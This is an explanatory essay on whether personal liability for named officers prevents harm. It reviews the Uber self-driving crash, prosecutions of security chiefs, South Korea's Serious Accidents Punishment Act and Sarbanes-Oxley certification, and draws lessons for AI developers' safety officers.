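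Elish wrote before the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had finished its work. In November 2019 the board concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. But it also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The board criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk.

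Uber's managers and engineers had made several decisions that left the driver as the last protection. The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. It had also delayed the software's emergency response by one second to avoid braking for false alarms. A few months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager.

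A county prosecutor decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. She gave little reasoning in her published letter. One likely difficulty is that Uber's actions were only indirectly connected to the death, whereas the driver was in the car and looking away from the road. Arizona had also deliberately kept its rules for testing self-driving cars light, so Uber had few specific duties to break.

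Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

Uber did change its practices. It suspended testing immediately, and Arizona's governor barred it from testing there. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two employees in each car, turned on automatic emergency braking and kept speeds down. It sold the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, at the end of 2020.

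All of these changes came before Vasquez's plea, and most came before prosecutors had charged her, so her punishment can't explain them. The death, the suspension and the federal investigation are much more likely causes. Her punishment might have done some good by teaching other safety drivers to put away their phones, but it gave nobody a reason to put the second person back in the car.

Vasquez was partly to blame. She had a working brake pedal and was not doing her one important task. But she had only some power over what happened in her car that night and none over how Uber had designed its tests, and a fair system would have made her answer only for what she could control. Someone else should have answered for the design of the tests, and no one did in a criminal court.

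### Security chiefs

Corporate security chiefs and heads of safety at AI developers have very similar jobs. Both try to prevent rare disasters that nobody can rule out, and both must often ask colleagues to delay something profitable. Recent American cases against two security chiefs are therefore the best available hint of how personal liability might affect heads of safety.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer. In November 2016, ten days after he testified to the Federal Trade Commission about an earlier data breach, hackers told Uber that they had taken more of its data, which included the records of 57 million passengers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through a programme for rewarding researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan did not tell the commission, which was still investigating Uber's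 security.

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in 2017. He had the breach investigated, disclosed it and fired Sullivan. In 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle with the states. Federal prosecutors later agreed not to charge the company, which admitted its part in the concealment and cooperated in the case against Sullivan.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so he had no felony to conceal. An appeal court rejected this argument and upheld his conviction in March 2025.

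The jury convicted Sullivan for hiding the hack from the commission while it was asking questions, not for failing to stop the hackers. Many security chiefs nevertheless saw the case as a warning that they could go to prison because somebody had hacked their company. Sullivan was senior enough to know the facts, had the money to pay for silence, and could have told the commission the truth. Because he was convicted for his own concealment, he was not a scapegoat, and calling him one makes real scapegoats harder to recognise.

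Still, Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, knew about the breach and the payment at the time. Prosecutors never charged him, and the judge who sentenced Sullivan asked why. Punishing a person who deserves it can also benefit someone more senior.

Tim Brown's case was closer to what security chiefs feared. He was head of security at SolarWinds, whose software large companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in one of its updates, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it before anyone found out in December 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued both the company and Brown for fraud. It alleged that they had overstated the quality of the company's security practices to investors while staff, including Brown, described serious weaknesses internally.

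In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about what SolarWinds had said after discovering the attack. He let the SEC proceed with a claim about a statement on the company's website that described its security practices in detail. That claim survived because a court could compare specific promises with internal records. Certification is easier to enforce than a general duty to be careful for the same reason. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case without a penalty. SolarWinds had kept Brown throughout, given him the title of chief information security officer, and rebuilt the way it produced software.

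SolarWinds began making changes under a new chief executive well before the SEC sued, so the attack prompted them, not the case against Brown. Brown spent two years as a defendant in a case that ended without a finding against him. Lawyers for drug executives had made the same complaint, that most of the harm comes from being accused.

Surveys suggest how other security chiefs reacted. In 2024 Proofpoint, a security company, surveyed 1,600 of them in 16 countries. About two-thirds worried about being personally liable, and around seven in ten said they would not join a company that did not insure them against it. In a survey published by BlackFog, another security company, a similar share of security leaders said stories of personal liability had worsened their opinion of the job. Fastly, which sells internet services, found a more encouraging response among employers. Roughly nine in ten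 organisations had changed their policies in the previous year because of such worries, and about four in ten had given their security chief a greater role in board-level strategic decisions.

These figures are weak evidence. All three companies sell products to the people they surveyed, and saying you would refuse an uninsured job is much easier than refusing one. US rules from 2023 also required listed companies to describe how their boards oversee cybersecurity, which would have brought security chiefs closer to the board anyway. The pattern is still plausible. Insurance seems to have been the most popular demand, though it does the least for anyone outside the company, and a minority of security chiefs gained more influence over decisions.

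### Five questions about power

These cases suggest five questions to ask about anyone whom a law or a company names as responsible:

1. Can they stop the dangerous activity, or a release?
2. Can they spend money on preventing harm?
3. Do they see the evidence of danger?
4. Can they reach the board without going through the person they may need to complain about?
5. Can they refuse to sign or approve something and keep their job?

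The table applies the questions to the people above. Some of the answers are judgements from thin records, especially for the two drug executives.

| Person | Stop it? | Spend money? | See the evidence? | Reach the board? | Refuse and stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting editor | No | No | Could read the paper, but too late to matter | No | No, since refusing defeated the purpose of the job |
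| Drug vice-president | Doubtful | Some | Perhaps | Perhaps | Doubtful |
| Three Mile Island operators | Not the managers' earlier decisions | No | No, the instruments misled them | No | Doubtful |
| Air France pilots | No, once in the air | No | Partly, among confusing warnings | No | Did not arise |
| Tempe safety driver | Her own car only | No | The road, but not the software's flaws | No | Unknown |
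| Joe Sullivan | Yes, he could have ended the concealment | Yes | Yes | He reached the chief executive | Unknown, but he did not try |
| Tim Brown | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly through superiors | Unknown |

Sullivan comes closest to an accountable officer, and his punishment is the easiest to defend. The sitting editor is only a figurehead. Brown's case shows that seeing the evidence may mean little if other people control the budget and the release dates. He could write down that the company was vulnerable, but his warnings then became evidence against him.

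The most important questions are whether the person can stop the activity and whether they can see the evidence. Someone who lacks either is a figurehead, whatever else they have. Money matters less to someone who can stop the activity, because colleagues will soon find the funds to restart it. Access to the board matters most when the chief executive is pressing for a release, but it will do little good if the chief executive also controls the board, as some founders do.

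Job security affects all the other answers. The invented officer in the earlier example had a formal veto but gave in to keep a $100,000 bonus, and fear of dismissal would be a stronger pressure. A company could protect the officer with a long notice period, a payment that the chief executive can't cancel, or a rule that only the board may remove the officer. An officer who has refused approval and kept the job is more convincing evidence of power than any of these protections.

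For most of the questions, an outsider can ask for records instead of relying on a job description. At an AI developer, an inspector could look for dated examples of tests or releases that the officer delayed against the wishes of the people running them, check whether the officer's budget requests succeeded, and trace who received a few past warnings. At OpenAI, tracing warnings in June 2026 would have shown that the observation from late May had not reached everyone who needed it. One missing record proves little, since an officer who has never stopped anything may work at an unusually careful company, but several missing records should worry a regulator.

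Courts already check whether an officer had power when the officer claims to have had none, but only after someone has been harmed. The figurehead then needs evidence that the company would rather keep quiet. In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Sam Buell on the Responsibility Gap in Corporate Crime*, the law professor Sam Buell doubts that the responsible corporate officer doctrine could close what he calls the responsibility gap, even if courts extended it to serious crimes and to the people at the top.

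A regulator could ask the same questions when a company names its officer, and reject a nominee who fails them. The company would then have to give that person more power or name somebody who already has it, possibly the chief executive. The regulator would need to ask again each year, because a company can take away an officer's power without changing their title.

The test must also cover people the law doesn't name. When South Korea threatened chief executives with prison over workplace deaths, many companies appointed safety chiefs, and prosecutors then had to work out who really ran safety. Power over one's own department may not extend to suppliers, as the technology chief of the British bank TSB found when regulators fined him personally over a failed computer migration. An AI developer's safety chief could have the same problem with a testing contractor or a cloud provider, so an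 inspector should ask whether the chief can stop work that other companies do for the developer.

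## What happened to workplace deaths when chief executives faced prison

Checking that a named person has real power helps a regulator choose whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't show that holding that person responsible prevents harm. Criminologists have tested for decades whether legal penalties make companies obey the law. South Korea has come close to an experiment on this by threatening chief executives with prison over deaths at work.

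### What deters companies in general

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, reviewed 106 studies of what governments do to prevent corporate crime. They sorted the measures into six groups: laws, punishments such as fines and arrests, milder steps such as warning letters, regulatory policies such as inspections, other sanctions, and combinations of these. To compare studies that measured different things, they converted each result into an effect size, which shows on a common scale how strongly a measure changed behaviour.

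The evidence was thin, with enough data to calculate an average effect for only 19 of 40 possible categories. Most of the averages showed less offending, but few were statistically significant (too large to put down to chance), and in some categories the measure seemed to make offending worse. Laws had a modest effect on companies, but only in studies that compared companies at a single point in time. Such studies can't easily show whether strict laws make companies honest or places with honest companies pass strict laws. Punishments also tended to reduce offending, but the effect was rarely significant.

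The older studies and those with the weakest designs found the strongest effects. Some only asked people how they would behave in an imagined situation, without observing any companies.

Two years later, largely the same team combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of laws, punishments, regulatory policy and combinations of measures (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016, *What Works?*). Regulatory policy was the only measure that significantly deterred companies on its own, though that result varied with the type of study. Combinations consistently deterred both companies and individuals.

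The finding on regulatory policy looks uncertain, because the 2014 review had found a consistent effect on individuals but a mixed one on companies. The finding on combinations is better supported, since both reviews reached it.

John Braithwaite, who had interviewed drug executives in the 1980s, commented on the second review in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016). He thought its conclusions credible within the considerable limits of the data, and considered inspections especially important because they detect offences. By raising the chance of being caught, inspections also raise the expected penalty. Schell-Busey and colleagues attribute the success of combined measures to the variety of corporate crime. An inspector's advice may be enough for a company that broke a rule through ignorance, while one that broke it for profit may need a threat. The reviews could not establish which combination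 works best, and Braithwaite considers this the obvious next question.

He also advised researchers to measure harm, such as deaths and injuries, instead of counting corporate crimes. Recorded crimes can rise because inspectors are looking harder, whereas a death at work is difficult to hide. Researchers can follow this advice in South Korea, where a law threatens named individuals. Neither review examined laws of that kind separately.

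### The Korean law

Korean workplaces had been getting safer long before the law. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) reports that the rate of fatal accidents fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, although part of the drop came from a narrower definition adopted in 2011. The rate was still about three times that of 15 European Union countries.

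In April 2020, twelve years after a similar fire killed 40 people, a fire at a half-built cold-storage warehouse killed 38 workers. The owner and the builder received little or no punishment because the dead workers were employed by contractors. Public anger led South Korea's parliament to pass the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021). The act borrowed from Britain's corporate manslaughter law, which punishes only companies, but it also made chief executives liable to prison.

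The Act applies to the business owner or the "responsible managing officer", meaning either the person who represents the business and has general authority over it or a person in charge of safety "in a corresponding manner". That person must set up a safety system with enough staff and money, act to prevent any accident from happening again, and carry out government orders to fix problems. These duties also cover contractors' workers at sites the company actually controls.

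If a breach of these duties leads to a death, the officer faces at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won, about $750,000 at 2023 exchange rates. The one-year minimum doesn't guarantee time in prison, because a judge can choose the fine instead or suspend the sentence, which leaves the officer free unless he or she offends again. The company can also be fined up to 5 billion won unless it supervised the work properly.

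The Act took effect in January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 employees and building projects worth at least 5 billion won. Smaller businesses had until January 2024, and those with fewer than five employees remain exempt.

### Comparing companies inside and outside the law

Because the Act took effect at different times for large and small companies, researchers could compare the two groups. A difference-in-differences study compares how accidents changed in each group. The companies not yet covered help researchers estimate how much accidents would have fallen without the Act, and comparing changes rather than 2023 levels helps account for other differences between large and small companies.

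Suppose that injuries per 10,000 workers fell from 50 to 44 in covered companies after a law began, and from 80 to 76 in other companies. The method estimates the law's effect as the difference between the two declines, 6 minus 4, or 2 fewer injuries per 10,000 workers. This estimate is right only if the injury rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can't observe that, so they usually check whether the two rates moved in parallel before the law.

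In the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, Park, Woo and Lee applied the method to national accident statistics from 2017 to 2023. They found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths nationwide. But recorded occupational disease fell significantly in construction, which they interpreted as an early improvement in prevention.

There are three reasons for caution about the disease result. Many occupational diseases take years to develop, so cleaner sites in 2022 could have prevented only some of the cases diagnosed by 2023. A change in which cases companies or officials recorded could also have produced this result. Finally, the study tested several outcomes in several industries, which raises the odds that one would look significant by chance.

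There is also reason to be cautious about the lack of a fall in deaths. At the 2021 rate, a company with 1,000 workers would expect one fatal accident about every 23 years, so two years of data contain few deaths and are heavily affected by chance. Many companies prepared during 2021, after parliament had passed the Act but before it took effect. Any lives this saved would lower the number of deaths in the period before the law and make the law look less effective. Small companies knew the law would apply to them from 2024, and some may have improved safety early. Many also worked as contractors on sites where a large company's chief executive was already liable for their workers' safety. If small companies, which served as the comparison group, became safer because of the law, the method would understate its effect.

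The study is therefore weak evidence against a modest benefit from prison sentences, and better evidence against a large one. A similar AI law would be even harder to evaluate, because there are only a few leading AI developers and disasters would be much rarer than deaths on building sites. Researchers would have to compare things like delayed releases and testing budgets instead.

A US study with the same method reached a more encouraging result. In January 2009 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that company officers who do not sit on the board owe shareholders the same duties as directors, so shareholders could sue them for breaching those duties. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) compared workplaces owned by companies incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces owned by companies incorporated elsewhere. In the two years after the ruling,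 injury rates at the Delaware companies fell by about 8 to 11% relative to the others. Injury rates in the two groups had moved in parallel during the three years before the ruling.

The ruling arose from a dispute over the sale of a small financial company, not workplace accidents, so a run of deaths is unlikely to have both prompted the change in the law and distorted the figures. The financial crisis was under way at the time, but Shen and colleagues found that it had not affected the two groups differently. However, employers reported the injuries themselves, and an officer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to report fewer of them.

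Injuries fell most at companies whose risk executives were powerful, judged by their pay relative to the chief executive's. They also fell more at companies that already had a system for managing risk across the business, and less at companies short of money. This is the best evidence so far that a personal threat works better on an officer with real power than on a figurehead, although relative pay is a crude measure of power. The threat was a civil lawsuit, whose costs officers can often pass on to the company or its insurer, so the threat of prison may not be essential to reducing injuries.

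### Deaths since the law began

The Korean labour ministry's main count covers deaths the ministry investigates because the employer may have broken safety rules. The count began in 2022, the year the Act took effect, so it tracks deaths under the law but has no earlier figures to compare them with.

Construction is Korea's deadliest industry. 비즈한국's *3 Years of the Serious Accidents Punishment Act* gives 341 construction deaths in 2022, 303 in 2023 and 276 in 2024, a fall of 19% in two years. But the number of projects started fell by about 24% in 2023 and another 6% in 2024, so deaths per new project rose. The number of construction workers fell by less than 3%, so deaths per worker fell by about 17%. Both measures are imperfect, because work continues for years on projects that started before the slump, and workers who still have jobs may spend fewer days on site. Jung Jin-woo, a professor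 of safety engineering, concluded that deaths had not fallen meaningfully, even though the government and companies had greatly increased their safety staff and budgets.

In 2025 construction deaths rose again, to 286 of the 605 deaths in all industries. Financial News' *One in Two Fatal Industrial Accident Victims Works in Construction* (2026) reports that deaths on the smallest sites, with projects worth less than 500 million won, rose by 25, more than the total increase in construction. Many of the companies running such sites had come under the Act the year before. The government had declared a "war on industrial accidents", but experts quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025) warned that harsher penalties alone could not help small sites that lack staff and money.

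Deaths then dropped sharply. The table shows the figures for all industries in the first nine months of each year, as reported in Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026).

| January to September | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 |
| 2023 | 459 |
| 2024 | 443 |
| 2025 | 457 |
| 2026 | 366 |

In the first half of 2026, construction deaths fell by 24% while the number of construction sites rose from 900,000 to 1.03 million, according to Asia Economy's *253 Workers Died in Industrial Accidents in the First Half* (2026). A building slump therefore can't explain the 2026 fall in deaths. Manufacturing deaths rose, however, to 132 in the first nine months of the year, including 14 in one factory fire in March.

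The threat of prison doesn't explain the 2026 fall well either, because the Act's penalties had been the same since 2022, but enforcement had changed. *South Korea sharpens labour and safety enforcement in 2026* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to increase the number of labour inspectors significantly and replace routine checks with targeted ones. The ministry credits its own inspections and prevention work, though it has an interest in doing so. Still, the findings of the two reviews of corporate deterrence give reason to expect that more inspections would help. Kang also wrote, shortly before the Act took effect, that Korea could not reach European levels of safety without a better inspection strategy.

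Fear of prison may also have contributed. In September 2025 a court sentenced the head of a battery company to 15 years in prison over a fire, by far the longest sentence under the Act at the time, and other chief executives almost certainly knew about it. An appeal court cut the sentence to four years the following spring. The death figures cannot separate the effect of the inspectors from the effect of that sentence.

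### What the courts did

By the end of 2024, courts had decided 31 cases under the Act and convicted the defendants in 29. Only four of those convictions led to time in prison. Judges suspended the sentence in 23 others and imposed fines in two. In the first of the four, a court jailed a chief executive after a 1.2-ton steel plate crushed a worker's legs and killed him (The Korea Times, 2023).

Later rulings followed the same pattern. According to court data in 장 (2026), *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’*, trial courts had imposed 107 prison terms under the Act by June 2026 and suspended 98 of them, leaving nine that defendants had to serve. In final cases, the average company fine was 98 million won (roughly $73,000), which is about 2% of the maximum and too little to trouble a large company.

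Between January 2022 and June 2026, more than 2,100 workers died in accidents that the ministry investigated, not counting the last three months of each year. Nine prison terms is very few by comparison, even though the Act did not cover all of the workers' employers and some accidents killed several people. The expected penalty was too small to frighten an executive who calculated it.

Cases are also slow. According to Asia Economy, the National Assembly Research Service, which advises the Korean parliament, surveyed 1,252 cases under the Act and found that investigators had not finished 917 of them. The acquittal rate was 10.7%, more than three times the rate for criminal cases in general. The survey found a significant fall in deaths only at workplaces with 5 to 49 staff, which the Act did not cover for its first two years.

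In September 2026 the commission that sets Korea's sentencing guidelines considered a normal range of 18 months to four years for a fatal accident, and up to 15 years in the worst cases. It has not yet set a date for adopting the guidelines.

### Safety chiefs

Companies reacted to the Act well before the first conviction. When it took effect, eight of the ten largest builders had a chief safety officer, according to Park's *Daewoo E&C, HDC unprepared for industrial accident law*. Six of the eight had created or filled the post in the previous four months. Most of the ten also planned to stop work nationwide from the day the Act took effect through the Lunar New Year holiday, so that their executives would not be the first to face punishment. An AI developer that paused a dangerous test for the same reason would count as more careful, at least until it resumed testing.

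Some of the changes cost companies significant money. Choi and Hwang, in *Companies Busy 'Expanding Safety Organizations' Ahead of Serious Accident Punishment Act Enforcement*, reported that Dongkuk Steel had expanded its safety staff by 40% and Hyundai Heavy Industries by 20%. In June 2026, 이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* reported that companies' safety budgets had grown faster than their research budgets. Comparing growth in safety and research budgets is the fair way to judge AI developers' safety spending too.

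The Act holds liable the head of the business "or" a person with corresponding authority over safety. Appointing a safety chief could therefore make that officer accountable, but it could also protect the chief executive, who could argue that prosecutors should charge the safety chief instead.

A version of this argument succeeded in the first major case. Two days after the Act took effect, a quarry run by Sampyo Industries collapsed. Prosecutors charged the group's chairman, Jeong Dowon, alleging that he had allowed and ordered a dangerous digging method to increase output. A court acquitted him in February 2026, and prosecutors appealed. Asia Economy's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions* explains that the company had a separate chief executive who managed safety staff and their budget, and that the court found no proof the chairman had interfered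 enough to keep that executive from doing the job.

In October 2026, Korea's Supreme Court set out a test for who is liable as the head of a business. The case concerned a June 2024 fire that killed 23 people at the battery company Aricell's factory, where staff had stacked lithium batteries in a work area and a corridor. Batteries there had exploded three times in 2021 and 2022, and another had caught fire two days before. According to 최 (2026), in *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정*, the court held that the head is whoever has the final say over the organisation, staff and budget, whatever their title. A safety chief takes on the liability only if the head has delegated comparable authority and the chief makes the final decisions within an allotted staff and budget. Judges must look at who actually gave instructions and approved decisions. The head remains liable in any area where the safety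 chief can't decide alone.

Aricell had nobody who met this test, so the court upheld the conviction of its chief executive, Park Soonkwan, and his four-year sentence. The appeal court had reduced the sentence from 15 years, partly because it acquitted him on some points and partly because he had settled with victims. His son, who ran operations, received seven years.

A regulator should apply a test close to the court's to a named AI safety officer. A company gains some protection for its chief executive only if it gives up power by appointing somebody with real control over safety staff and money, rather than a figurehead. Lawmakers should want companies to make that trade. The chief executive still decides how much money the safety chief gets, and presumably remains liable if it is far too little, though the court has yet to decide a case on that point.

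Even with the test, prosecutors can lose against the person at the top and win against those below. 서울신문's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (November 2026) reported the trial over a mechanic killed while repairing a tractor at an air-cargo company. The court acquitted the chief executive of charges under the Act but gave the safety manager and a team leader suspended sentences under older laws.

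### "Bulletproof documents"

Five weeks after the Act began, Asia Economy's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* quoted a safety manager who complained that everyone on site was busy with these documents. Another said that only paperwork for headquarters had increased. Lawyers had noticed that prosecutors must prove that the executive's breach caused the accident, and that a company with well-documented policies had a good chance of stopping them from proving it.

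The early verdicts gave companies reason to think paperwork would help. In the 29 convictions through 2024, courts most often faulted defendants for lacking a procedure to find and fix hazards (24 cases) or standards for judging their safety managers (22). They cited a failure to plan or spend a safety budget in only six. Writing a procedure is much cheaper than hiring staff or slowing down a building project. Choi Myeong-ki, a professor who studies industrial sites, observed that companies had the legally required people and departments on paper, but these weren't working properly on site.

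The Aricell ruling makes this defence harder. The company had rules and a plan for assessing risks, but the Supreme Court said they did not count because they did not specifically address the danger of lithium. Aricell had also stopped doing the assessments in 2023. A judge applying the same approach to an AI developer would ask whether its safety policy dealt with the particular model and test that caused the harm, and whether staff had followed it.

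Even a sincere chief executive may not be able to prevent every accident. *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) uses game theory, the mathematics of how people respond to each other's choices, to show that punishing managers more severely does not guarantee fewer accidents. The outcome also depends on how much control managers have over workers. An AI developer may have even less control over its agents, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

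Spending on compliance may also displace other spending. A study described in Asia Economy's *Keimyung University Professor Kyunghyun Kim's Team Empirically Analyzes* found that companies in accident-prone industries received lower environmental and social ratings after the Act. The researchers attributed this to the Act's costs, but bad publicity about accidents could also have lowered the ratings.

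### Who got convicted

The Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, complained in its review of the first 31 cases that the heads of small and medium-sized companies would keep bearing the punishment under a badly written law, and it wanted parliament to relax the Act. The Korean Construction Workers Union agreed that large companies were escaping punishment but wanted harsher penalties. In early 2025 it said that courts had not punished a single large builder with repeated fatal accidents, and it called for prison sentences, starting with the main contractors.

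According to Asia Economy's *113 Workers Die from Industrial Accidents at Top 10 Construction Companies*, 113 workers died at the ten biggest builders between 2020 and 2024, and deaths did not decline after the Act took effect. These companies had appointed safety chiefs most promptly.

Running a large company no longer guarantees that an executive escapes conviction. In November 2026 a court convicted the former chief executive of SeAH Besteel, a large steelmaker where five workers had died at one plant since the Act took effect. He received a two-year prison sentence, suspended for three years (김, 2026, *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*). The plant's former manager received the same sentence.

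Small companies are easier to prosecute. Many can't afford even the paperwork, so prosecutors find an obvious breach. Their owners also tend to make the decisions that lead to an accident, whereas several layers of management separate the head of a large company from the site. Prosecutors have found the heads of large companies hardest to convict, although a lawyer quoted about the Sampyo case said that parliament passed the Act because courts were punishing plant managers while chief executives in Seoul neglected to invest in safety.

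Leading AI developers are much more like the large builders than the small ones. They can afford good lawyers, detailed policies and a head of safety, and their chief executives rarely run tests themselves. A similar AI law would probably run into the same difficulty if it relied on prosecutors to prove, after a disaster, how a chief executive's decisions had caused it.

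## What named responsibility did in banking and financial reporting

Under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, prosecutors have to wait for an accident and then prove that a chief executive's failures caused it. Financial regulators have tried to avoid that problem by making officers commit themselves in advance. In the United States, the heads of listed companies sign a statement about their companies' accounts. In Britain, each senior banker has a written list of responsibilities. A much older arrangement in New England put bankers' own money at risk, and of the three, it is the one with the strongest evidence that it changed how bankers ran their banks.

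### What American executives sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 after huge accounting frauds at companies such as Enron, an energy trader, and WorldCom, a telephone company. A chief executive accused of such a fraud can say that the accountants hid it. To make that excuse harder, Congress required chief executives and finance chiefs to sign for the accounts personally.

Executives sign two statements. In the one required by section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, they certify that the company's financial filings are accurate and vouch for the internal controls that produce the figures, according to *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces this section and can act against careless officers as well as dishonest ones.

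Section 906, a criminal provision codified at *18 U.S.C. § 1350*, requires both officers to certify that each periodic report fully complies with the securities laws. An officer who signs knowing that the report doesn't comply faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the officer did so wilfully. An article in Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) pointed out that, on its face, the section has no criminal penalty for an officer who never submits a certification.

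Nobody who runs a large company can check every figure, so many companies ask lower-level managers to sign "sub-certifications" that the two officers can rely on. Lynn (2022) suggests that companies plan what to do if someone refuses to sign. A refusal may be the most useful result of the process, because the chief executive learns of a problem before the accounts go out. But a full set of signatures also helps the chief executive show later that they relied on others in good faith. A junior accountant who signs to avoid trouble becomes a figurehead for one small part of the accounts.

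### The Scrushy acquittal

Richard Scrushy, founder of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive whom prosecutors charged with false certification. They accused him and his colleagues of recording as much as $2.7 billion of fake revenue over six years. Two other former executives had already pleaded guilty to crimes that included false certification. Scrushy went to trial in January 2005, and the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts on the 21st day of deliberations. PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges* reported that legal experts had watched the case closely because it was the first under the Act.

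Scrushy had signed the accounts, but prosecutors also had to prove that he knew they were false, as they would in an ordinary fraud trial. One lawyer quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* called the charge "just another variation" on the claim that the chief executive had committed fraud. Other lawyers thought that adding it to the case against Bernard Ebbers, the WorldCom chief convicted of fraud, would only have produced one more guilty verdict. A signature therefore adds little to a criminal case if prosecutors must also prove knowledge. Shareholders needed less proof in their civil case against Scrushy, and in 2009 an Alabama judge found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

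### How rarely anyone pays for a false signature

Madigan, in *SOX*, reported that only a handful of cases had reached court four years after the Act, and asked whether the law was faulty or prosecutors didn't need it. The SEC should have had an easier job, since it can act against negligence and needs less proof than a criminal prosecutor. But *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) found that over two decades, SEC enforcement against the heads of companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American listed companies, was "nearly nonexistent".

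According to *Unflexed Muscle*, a 2025 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions between 2020 and 2024 that accused a chief executive or finance chief of breaking the certification rule. It brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in its 2023 financial year and 583 in the next. It has apparently only once brought a case solely about a knowingly false certification, and never one solely about a negligent one. Normally it adds the charge to a fraud case, which requires proof of worse conduct, and the defendants usually run small companies.

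Officers' honesty can't be the only reason there are so few cases, because the SEC keeps finding false accounts and relies on the fraud charge when it does. Steinberg and Steinberg call this a deliberate policy choice. They expect accounts to become more accurate if the SEC enforces the rule against large and small companies alike, but they can't test this because their data cover only enforcement.

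In the hypothetical example of the officer who signs a yearly safety statement, the threat was strong when inspectors caught 30% of false statements and weak when they caught 1%. Nobody knows how many false certifications the SEC misses, but its record suggests a catch rate closer to 1% than 30%, at least for large companies.

Research on white-collar crime in general is more encouraging about penalties. A working paper by Hopkins, Donelson and Tillet, described by UVA Darden, examined more than 7,000 alleged offences and found that executives were 23% less likely than other suspects to be prosecuted. Once charged, they were 12% more likely to go to jail, and their sentences were nearly eight months longer. Overall, their expected penalty was about the same as that of other suspects. Prosecutors seem to focus on executives against whom they have emails or a whistleblower, which gives dishonest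 executives a reason to avoid incriminating emails.

### Less of one manipulation, perhaps more of another

Even if few officers were punished, the Act may have frightened others into reporting honestly. To find out, researchers have studied how companies manipulate their profits.

A company that needs another $3 million of profit to meet a target can change an accounting estimate. For example, it can assume that customers will fail to pay $2 million of their bills instead of $5 million, which raises profit by $3 million without bringing in any cash. Accountants call the gap between profit and cash "accruals", so this is called accrual manipulation. The company can also cut $3 million from maintenance or research, which raises this year's profit by the same amount but may well cost shareholders more later. Researchers call this real earnings management. An officer who certifies the accounts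 may be signing a false statement if the company changed the estimate, but if it cut spending, the accounts are accurate.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, looked for both in the accounts of 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005. To separate suspicious accruals from ordinary ones, they estimated this equation for each industry in each year:

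TA / A = k₁(1 / A) + k₂(ΔRev / A) + k₃(PPE / A) + ε

TA is the company's total accruals, A its assets a year earlier, ΔRev the change in its revenue, and PPE the value of its property, plant and equipment. The three k values show what accruals are normal in that industry and year. The remainder, ε, is the part of accruals that the company's growth and equipment don't explain, and a large remainder suggests manipulation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is rough, because some companies have unusual accruals for innocent reasons.

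Cohen and colleagues found that accrual manipulation rose steadily until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, with an especially large increase in the scandal years of 2000 and 2001, and then fell significantly. Real earnings management declined before the Act and rose significantly after it. Companies that had only just met an important target, and so had the most obvious reason to cheat, showed the same switch. The switch is plausible because auditors are less likely to question a spending cut than a strange estimate. In a survey they cite, 80% of participants said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target.

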